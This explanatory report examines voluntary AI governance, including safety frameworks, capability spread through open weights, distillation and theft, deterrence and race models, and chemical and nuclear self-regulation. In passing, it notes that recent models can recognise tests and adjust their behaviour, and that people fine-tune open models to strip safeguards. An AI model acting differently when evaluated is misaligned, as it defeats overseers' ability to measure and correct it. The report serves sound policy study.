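# Voluntary AI governance, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and the options for enforcement

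## Voluntary governance, the spread of capabilities and the parts of enforcement

Voluntary AI governance consists of rules that AI developers adopt by choice and can change or abandon without legal penalty. Most of these rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The rules usually take the form of a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous and says what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and by late 2025 at least a dozen developers had one. Governments encouraged the practice, first at the White House in 2023 and then at a summit in Seoul in 2024, but attached no penalties to it.

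A representative promise is roughly that a developer will keep a model behind filters that are hard to get around if the model could seriously help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. Suppose five developers make this promise and keep it, but a sixth company that never made it posts an unfiltered model for anyone to download. Anyone planning an attack will use the unfiltered model. The same would happen if one of the five rewrote its policy and released such a model. The outcome therefore depends on what the least restrained capable developer does, whatever the others have promised. This spread of a dangerous AI ability from the first developer to others, including people who accept no oversight, is called capability proliferation.

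Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### Two ways of failing to distinguish

The claim that voluntary governance does not distinguish the two futures can mean that outsiders cannot tell which one they are in. This is a failure of verification, in which outsiders check that a developer or state is doing what it promised. The claim can also mean that nothing in the pledges makes the safer future more likely. This is a failure of enforcement, which requires someone outside the developer who can detect a breach, rule on it and penalise or stop it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled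 Guarantees* (2025), a study of compliance mechanisms built into AI chips, distinguishes verification, which gives guarantees about what has happened so far, from enforcement, which extends those guarantees to the future.

The evidence for the verification failure is fairly direct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria and concluded that published documents cannot show whether commitments turn into practice. A company may do less than it promises, but one with modest public promises may also have strict internal procedures. Publishing more documents helps only to a limited extent. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI welcomed the risk reports and roadmaps that Anthropic introduced in 2026 but found that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

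In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed embedded evaluators, outside staff with employee-like access who check whether a company keeps its commitments, much as supervisors sit inside some banks. Anthropic committed unilaterally to doing this. Such evaluators could do much to fix the verification failure at companies that admit them. They would do much less about enforcement, because a company could carry on after an evaluator reported a breach.

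The two failures also make each other worse. Anthropic has promised to stay in line with its stricter industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same, but someone has to give it grounds for that confidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more generally that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement. A sincere developer therefore looks much like a cynical one to its rivals, who plan with that in mind.

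### Four routes by which a capability spreads

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers use the model only through its own service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Safeguards are measures against misuse, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and bans on users. Most of them work only while the developer controls access to the weights.

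A dangerous capability can spread through independent development, when another developer trains a model that matches the first. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). But the catch-up lag, the time between one model reaching a capability and another matching it, is now measured in months. Open release spreads a capability fastest, because a single upload makes it available to everyone with the hardware to run the model.

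Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it gains some of that model's ability. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and they also distill each other's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Whoever trains a distilled model decides which safeguards to add.

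The remaining way for dangerous capabilities to spread is theft of model weights. A thief would have the most capable models without the reputational, legal or commercial constraints a company faces. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but judged that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The highest security standard described by the research organisation RAND is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, when it announced an earlier version of its policy, that meeting this standard is "currently not possible".

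A developer can pledge to limit open releases of its own models, guard against theft from its servers and act on suspicious accounts, but the pledge doesn't bind a rival that trains a comparable model from scratch.

A company can release a closed model openly at any time, but nobody can reverse an open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the field. That view carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, co-wrote the document. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers, but anyone who has stored or rehosted a copy still has it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) used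 it as an example.

Each time someone downloads a model, the developer loses the means to control that copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these means as monitoring use, limiting its rate, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and withdrawing the model. The new holder can fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples, until it stops refusing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* records that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Developers can add some protection before release by removing harmful material from the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this resists later tampering far better than defences added after training, but it may also reduce the model's useful abilities.

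Open release can still be the right choice. Outside researchers can audit open-weight models, hospitals can run them without sending patient data elsewhere, and speakers of small languages can adapt them. Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so mainly well-resourced actors could misuse them. The argument here concerns only models capable enough to be dangerous. Even for those, a developer can defend each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn that these increments can compound into a large total even if each looks acceptable. Developers could add a lot of risk this way without any of them breaking a promise.

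### The five parts of enforcement

For a rule to hold against a developer that would rather not follow it, five things have to be in place.

1. **A clear rule.** Everyone can say in advance which acts would break it. Anthropic found its own capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected: some models came close, and the available tests could not settle whether they had crossed.
2. **Detection.** Someone outside the developer can find a breach.
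3. **An independent judge.** A body other than the developer decides whether a breach took place.
4. **A cost or a stop.** That body can make the breach expensive, or prevent it.
5. **Reach over everyone who matters.** The rule binds every developer able to create the danger, including those who never agreed to it.

This test applies to each case that follows, from the White House pledges of 2023 to chip controls and treaties. It overlaps with older lists. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, borrows from the political scientist Mark Bovens a definition of accountability in which outsiders can observe conduct and a competent forum can demand justification and impose consequences. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* calls for a defined standard, an independent audit, authority to block a release, and incident reports afterwards. Both cover the first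 four parts reasonably well, but neither treats reach as a separate requirement. The audit proposal would begin with the largest frontier developers, which is sensible, but dangerous capabilities can spread through a smaller company or one in another country.

Existing institutions show what a regime can achieve without some parts of enforcement. The US Food and Drug Administration has nearly all of them for medical devices, since it reviews products before sale and can order recalls or withdraw authorisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency is strong on detection, because its inspectors can count centrifuges and trace fissile material, but any party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. The agency's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the underlying violations. Britain's AI Security Institute can test frontier models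 when companies grant access, but it cannot demand access or block a release.

Rost rates the developers' voluntary commitments as failing on four of six dimensions, including accountability, the worst result of the six arrangements he compares. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, and he acknowledges that the commitments' weak design could explain the result as well as the power of the models does. Detection is the part of enforcement that the models themselves make harder. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and recent models can often recognise a test and adjust their behaviour.

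The fourth part has to take a different form for open release because published weights cannot be recalled. A fine can discourage a company from repeating an offence, but it does nothing about weights that are already public. Regulators therefore have to be able to stop an open release before it happens, either through pre-release review (testing by a government or independent body) with a power to refuse, or through licensing, which forbids an activity unless an authority has permitted it.

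### The argument in premises

Put in order, the case against relying on voluntary governance alone looks like this.

1. A dangerous capability stays under oversight only while everyone who holds it keeps it there. (True by definition.)
2. Several developers can reach a given capability, the later ones soon after the first. (Empirical.)
3. Nobody can recall weights once they are public or stolen. (Empirical.)
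4. Voluntary governance imposes no legal penalty on a developer that never signs, or that signs and later revises. (True by definition.)
5. Forces other than law do not reliably restrain the least careful of the capable developers. (Empirical.)
6. Outsiders cannot tell from pledges which developers will keep them. (Empirical.)

The first five premises imply that voluntary governance alone does not secure the safer future. According to the sixth, the public may not find out in time. The argument leaves open whether any available law would do better, and a statute without reach would fail in much the same way as a pledge.

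Premise 3 is hard to dispute, and the framework study supports premise 6. The argument depends mostly on premise 5. The usual reason for believing it is a prisoner's dilemma, which formal models of AI races describe in detail: everyone gains if all are careful, but a developer that cuts corners while others hold back gains market share and time. OMFIF (2023), a forum for central banks and public investors, published an early prediction that companies would break their scaling policies if they feared that irresponsible competitors would win. There are also precedents outside safety frameworks. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, recounts how Google renounced AI for weapons and surveillance in 2018, after staff protests, and formally dropped the commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. He allows that the change may have been justified.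 Even so, companies can also drop voluntary commitments for bad reasons.

### Pledges as a stage on the way to law

Many informed people reject premise 5 or think it misses the purpose of pledges. Companies face pressure from recruits as well as courts, because they need frontier researchers, who can choose their employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few did so, the other companies became much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Insurers could add pressure by charging careless firms more, though there is little evidence that this works for AI.

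Pledges can also change conduct inside a company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the drafting of Anthropic's revised policy, says he believes the original policy produced protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) that the company would not otherwise have achieved. The work needed many departments that had other priorities, and a public standard gave them a common goal that would have been embarrassing to miss. He is unsure whether that goal deserved so much effort, but if his account is right, a pledge with no legal penalty changed what a frontier developer built.

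Voluntary commitments can also gain legal force. In a negligence suit, courts often ask what similar companies do, so a precaution that began as a promise can become part of the standard of reasonable care, even for a firm that never made the promise. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, from BBB National Programs, makes the same point about regulators, who often use voluntary standards as reference points. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes, so it has a stake in the matter. Wildeford's model is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and those practices later became the foundation of federal rules. On this view, the voluntary stage is useful because legislators tend to write bad rules for a technology nobody understands. His cautionary example is American environmental review, which can delay clean-energy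 projects for years.

AI governance has already moved partly from voluntary practice to regulation. Anthropic says that its framework and others like it helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, all of which make developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Karnofsky had hoped from the start that voluntary practice would serve as a "floor" for regulation.

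This is a serious case, and it shows that premise 5 is sometimes false of some developers. But it is weaker for the developer whose conduct determines which of the two futures occurs. Recruits, customers and insurers press hardest on companies with a reputation to protect, and a negligence suit needs a defendant within a court's jurisdiction. Much of the testimony also comes from interested parties. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argued some years earlier that the problem is structural, because those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it.

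Defenders of voluntary commitments concede that they have limits. Karnofsky does not think either the old policy or the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis, and he opposes getting responsible companies to slow down when others will not. Amodei presents Anthropic's latest voluntary steps as first moves towards legislation. The two camps therefore largely agree that legislation is needed, but they disagree about how much can safely depend on voluntary commitments until it passes. Aviation had decades to turn custom into regulation, and the industry could learn from each crash. Wildeford thinks pledges are a better start than critics allow, but he doubts there will be time for AI governance to develop the same way.

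## Promises without penalties in models, experiments and the chemical industry

How far others can safely rely on a developer's voluntary commitment depends on what the developer loses by breaking it. Economists have a standard formula for this, and many arguments about AI law concern one of its terms.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a developer has promised to hold a model back until certain safeguards are ready. Let *g* be what it gains by breaking the promise, *p* the chance that someone detects the breach and makes the charge stick, and *F* the penalty that follows. Keeping the promise brings nothing extra. Breaking it brings *g* for certain and costs *F* with probability *p*, so on average it brings *g* − *pF*. A developer that cares only about the average result keeps its promise when

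*p* × *F* > *g*

Under voluntary governance the legal part of *F* is zero, so *F* is mostly the damage to a company's reputation. That damage can be large, but it also depends on *p*, because people can't punish a breach they don't notice. Only internal resistance, such as engineers refusing to ship, works without detection.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer can gain $200 million by skipping safeguards it promised and releasing a model three months early. Outsiders have a 25% chance of finding out, which would cost the company $300 million through lost customers and staff. The expected cost is $75 million, so the company breaks its promise. If it admits embedded evaluators who raise the chance of detection to 90%, the expected cost rises to $270 million and it keeps its promise, although no law has changed. But if the early release is worth $1 billion, because the first seller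 takes most of a new market, the company breaks its promise even when detection is certain.

To deter the original breach by fines alone, a legislature would need to set the fine above *g*/*p*, which is $800 million if the chance of detection is one in four. If the law caps fines below *g*, they won't deter the breach even when detection is certain, unless damage to the company's reputation makes up the difference. A company also can't pay more than it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies would be "judgment-proof", the legal term for a defendant too poor to pay for the harm it caused.

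A regulator that can block a release can deter a breach with a smaller fine. If it catches the breach beforehand and blocks the release, the developer loses the gain and also pays the fine, so the expected gain from breaking the promise is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*. With the hypothetical $200 million gain and a 90% chance of detection, a fine of about $22 million cancels the expected gain. This is a large part of the case for reviewing models before release.

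All this concerns one developer, but the safer future needs every capable developer to hold back. Suppose there are ten, and each holds back with probability 0.95, independently of the rest. The chance that all ten hold back on a single decision is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. Raising that chance to 0.95 would require each developer to hold back with a probability of about 0.995. If each developer's probability stays at 0.95 and the ten face the same temptation over three generations of models, the chance that they all hold back every time drops to about 0.21.

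Real developers don't decide independently. A public scare or a new law can make all of them careful at once, which would push the figure above 0.60. As the catch-up lag runs out, more than ten companies can build the dangerous model, and each additional company lowers the figure.

### A race in which nobody can commit

The deterrence condition treats *g* as given, but in a race the gain from cutting corners depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with a deliberately simple contest in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster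 with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

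*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if that ratio is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both push safety down. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all.

They solved two further cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which everybody knows everybody's. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities known |
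|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The effect of information is the surprise. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to gamble, while a team that knows nothing can only play the averages. This sits awkwardly with voluntary governance, which leans heavily on publication. A report on a developer's safeguards may reassure its rivals, but a report on how close its model came to a dangerous threshold also tells them how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues don't conclude that secrecy is best, since it can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs. Their practical suggestions are to merge teams, share discoveries and agree on common aims. (Extra teams can even lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that gambled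 is then less likely to win.)

This model does not include promises, and adding promises without penalties would change nothing, because a team that announced full safety would have the same reason as before to reduce its safety slightly. Penalties for such reductions would change the equilibrium, as would less enmity between teams.

The model also leaves out the harm that losing teams can do, because it counts only the winner's precautions and ends the race when one team wins. A team that finishes fourth can still spread dangerous capabilities by posting its weights. The model therefore probably understates the problem of having many developers, at least for dangers that several of them can create one after another.

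### A race in which developers can sign

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) reports a more hopeful result. In its model, two developers race through many rounds of work towards a large prize. Taking safety precautions costs money and time. A developer that skips them moves *v* times as fast (*v* > 1) but runs a risk *r* of a disaster that wipes out its benefits.

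When the prize is far larger than everything else at stake, two safe developers can each expect half of it. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but *v* times sooner and only if there is no disaster, so each share is worth (1 − *r*)*v*/2. Both are therefore better off being safe when *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*.

In the model, developers copy whoever does best, and in a large population a strategy tends to spread if its payoffs against both types of opponent add up to more than the other strategy's. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, for a total of 1.5(1 − *r*)*v*. Safe development has the higher total only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*).

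Han and colleagues mostly used *v* = 1.5, which puts the two thresholds at about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, taking risks is better for everyone, and developers take them. Above 78%, developers do better by being cautious. The dilemma arises between the two thresholds, where everyone would gain from safety but imitation drives the population away from it.

Punishing all unsafe work would help in the dilemma zone, but it would also suppress useful risk-taking in the low-risk zone, and a regulator may not know which zone it is in. That is the over-regulation of the title. Han and colleagues instead let developers agree beforehand to be safe, and exposed only those who agreed to a sanction. This produces five strategies:

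- sign, stay safe if the other side signs, but leave punishment to others;
- refuse to sign, but stay safe anyway;
- sign and cheat;
- refuse to sign and take risks openly;
- sign, stay safe if the other side signs, and punish cheats.

In the main runs, the sanction cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer. Punishing also slows the punisher, by either 0.3 or 1 unit.

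Under these rules, the population behaves roughly as one would want. Open risk-takers dominate when the danger is low, punishers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers who are safe without signing dominate when the danger is high. But if punishers lose a lot relative to the harm they do to violators, some signers cheat. Han and colleagues stress that participants need an effective way to punish violators, and suggest that damaging a violator's public reputation might work. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing, but halving the strength of its sanction makes the dilemma zone less safe.

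Commitments work in this model when breaking them is penalized. Developers can decline to sign, but once they sign they are bound, and Han and colleagues say that legal contracts could hold them to it. This report defines that as enforcement with voluntary entry, so the model gives little support to a safety framework that its own author can rewrite.

In the model's dilemma zone, those who never sign lose out because each punisher plays safe only with fellow signers and races against everyone else. Anthropic's offer to follow stricter recommendations when its competitors do has roughly this conditional form. Conditional safety is a sensible way to avoid exploitation in a race for market share, but a poor response to someone who has just released a dangerous model, since the public gains nothing from a second reckless developer.

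In the model, the disaster also harms the developer that took the risk. In practice, someone who releases weights that later help with an attack may lose very little. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, developers will take risks they would avoid in the model.

### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

People often do better than such models predict. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and groundwater, where it's hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Each user gains by taking more, but together they can ruin the resource. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested that view in a laboratory version of the problem in *Covenants with and without a Sword*.

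The experiments varied whether participants could talk and whether they could punish each other. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not punish. Others could punish repeatedly but could not talk, and a third set talked once and could then punish repeatedly. Talk alone helped, although nothing bound participants to what they had said, and talk followed by punishment helped more. Participants imposed the punishments themselves, with no outside authority. An earlier conference version, *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, relates the design to fishers, irrigators and herders who watch each other and punish those who break their commitments.

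Later experiments suggest that communication matters even more. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a computer game in which participants moved avatars around a screen to harvest tokens. The researchers, who included Ostrom, found that communication did more good than penalties. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (2016), Cason and Gangadharan argued that earlier findings in favour of peer punishment came from games with unrealistically simple costs and benefits. In their more realistic version, punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not people could also make informal agreements, and most of the improvement came from the agreements.

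This is evidence against the bleakest reading of the deterrence condition. People who have talked do more than compare *pF* with *g*, and some of them keep an unenforceable promise because others do too. It also suggests that punishment may achieve little if people haven't first agreed on what they owe each other.

Still, the conditions in these experiments favored cooperation. Everyone who could damage the resource took part and could join the conversation, and everyone who damaged it lost by doing so. A fishing village can meet those conditions, but an industry whose pollution drifts over other people's houses does not, and neither does a group of AI developers with a capable rival that has stayed out of the talks.

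### Responsible Care

The chemical industry in effect ran a long field test of promises without penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Every member had to adopt the codes, which contained over a hundred management practices.

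The chemical industry's codes closely resemble AI safety frameworks. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes set standards for companies' practices, not their emissions. A company had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste, but it chose its own targets and could meet the requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year and submitted the result with its chief executive's signature, but no outside check was required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a member but had never done so.

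King and Lenox set out two rival predictions. If shame, shared norms and good advice are enough, members should have cleaned up faster than other companies. If they aren't, some companies should have joined to look responsible and then made less effort. Membership could even hide careless companies by making them look like careful ones.

To find out which happened, they used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American plants must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild solvent, and then measured whether each plant emitted more or less than expected for its size and line of business.

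The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and concentrated in chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. They were also dirtier than their peers. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left after 1990. They are cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it sped up members' improvement.

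The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. The decline sped up after 1990, but the faster improvement came from non-members. King and Lenox wonder whether the programme helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, and so looked dirtier relative to non-members than they were.

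One worry about this study is that the companies that joined were different to begin with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their earlier working paper illustrates the approach with the chemical company Dow. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may lead the whole company to join, which makes its Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Relying on this kind of accidental membership let them compare plants that were otherwise alike. Members' plants had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

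That exact figure may not be reliable, because the working paper, which covered fewer plants, found no average reduction and found an increase of 7 to 9% only in some versions of the analysis. But none of three attempts to measure the effect, using different methods, found that membership reduced pollution.

The evidence on accidents is more favorable to self-regulation, and critics tend to leave it out. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by 69.3%, or about three accidents a year for every hundred plants. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per hundred plants. Even using the smaller figure, the paper estimated savings of $180 million a year.

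The deterrence condition may explain why the same programme would reduce accidents but not pollution, though neither study tests this. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and makes the news, so *p* is close to one and a company gains from being careful even without a fine. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, a little at a time. If this is right, voluntary standards work best where a company would want to be careful anyway and mainly needs to learn how.

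King and Lenox also argue that while a fishing village that overfishes runs out of fish, a chemical company that pollutes suffers mainly through the industry's shared reputation, which a trade association can repair without reducing pollution. There is some evidence that the chemical association did repair it. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after the industry's crisis and shrank once the programme existed.

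### Adding outside certification

The association responded to the criticism in 2002 by announcing that members would need independent certification. Accredited firms had to audit every member's headquarters and plants by the end of 2007, with renewal every three years. King later described these changes with some satisfaction in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, and cited his own 2005 article as a sign that they were working.

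The article was published too early to judge the audits, which only began that year. Studies with later data are discouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared changes in emissions at member plants with changes at other chemical plants, and found that certification had no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

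A draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) suggests a possible explanation. The auditors certified that a company had a management system, with goals and procedures for meeting them, but not how much it emitted. In terms of the deterrence condition, the reform raised *p* for lacking a system, but a company that had one still faced no penalty for polluting.

In 1988 American laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required, and by 2002 they covered 75%, according to the same draft. This gives some support to the view that pledges are a stage on the way to law. It also makes the certification studies a little harder to interpret, because by then the law required much of what the auditors were checking, for members and non-members alike.

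### A self-regulator with a regulator behind it

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the standard example of self-regulation that works. American utilities founded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Its teams visit members' plants and examine how people run them. One consultant told E&E News, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that these reviews go "well beyond" what the government regulator does.

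INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as Congress's audit agency, the GAO, noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a member to the NRC, which could then send in its inspectors, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They call the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase from Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO. Referrals to the NRC are rare, but a utility that ignores INPO risks one, and a shutdown is expensive.

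Nuclear utilities also have a direct financial interest in how other utilities run their plants. Reddy explains in an essay on insurance and AI that, under the Price-Anderson Act, every licensed operator must help pay if any one of them has a major accident. The chemical companies had a stake in one another's conduct only through their reputation.

The evidence that INPO works is weaker than its fame suggests. The whole industry joined at once, so there are no non-members to compare it with, which is one reason Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give for studying chemicals instead. Nuclear safety may have improved because of the NRC, or because of the fear that followed Three Mile Island. The consumer group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's own reviews of the same plants, and concluded that the NRC had kept the industry's findings from the public and failed to act on problems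 in all eight areas they covered, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. A regulator that relies on a confidential industry body may become lenient, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

People who wanted to copy INPO have generally also wanted a strong government regulator behind it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the co-chairman of the White House commission told Claims Journal (2010) that the commission might propose a similar body for offshore drilling, in addition to strong federal regulation.

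### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI developers share some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are few such developers, and a disaster at one would hurt the rest. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies can use developers' own expertise. The evidence from chemical accidents suggests that this is right for dangers that developers themselves want to avoid. A company gains nothing from an agent that deletes its customers' files, and would probably welcome a rival's advice on preventing it.

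Promises without penalties become a problem when a danger would do the developer little harm. Releasing the weights of a model that could help with an attack is more like a chemical company's emissions than its explosions. The developer and its users benefit, while most of the harm would fall on strangers, perhaps years later and with no clear link to the developer.

Competition is also much harsher among frontier AI companies, which sell to the same customers and guard their methods, than it was among utilities, which mostly served their own regions and had few secrets to keep from each other. Antitrust law makes it hard for AI companies to punish one another because it restricts what competitors may do together. This was one reason the chemical association never developed strong penalties. Anyone who wants to apply the result of Han and colleagues to AI has to say who will slow down a company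 that breaks its promises, and how.

Certification is likely to come up repeatedly in AI policy, and the chemical industry's record suggests checking exactly what auditors certify. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes and criticises a family of proposals in which the state would set safety outcomes and license private organisations to compete to certify developers against them. Certifying outcomes would avoid the weakness of Responsible Care, but the scheme would have a different weakness if developers could choose the most lenient certifier, which is the objection in LawAI's title.

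It would also require someone to measure the outcomes. A federal law made every sizeable plant report its emissions, whether or not its owner had joined Responsible Care, so researchers could show that the program wasn't reducing pollution. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable record of how often safeguards fail, or of how much help a model has given to people planning harm. An AI version of Responsible Care could be as ineffective as the original for years before anyone could prove it.

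Several reactor startups are balking at joining INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. If they stay out, they will still need a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, whereas an American AI company that stays out of its industry's safety bodies needs no licence to release a model.

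## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major set of AI safety promises to a government. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. As in Responsible Care, the companies all made much the same promises, although some built frontier models and others built hardly any models.

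The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies would:

1. have staff and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour in new models, which is known as red-teaming;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with governments and each other;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
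5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments include no monitor and no penalty for a breach. Fortune (2023) reported on the day they were announced that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing. The White House called the promises a first step and wrote that managing the risks would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

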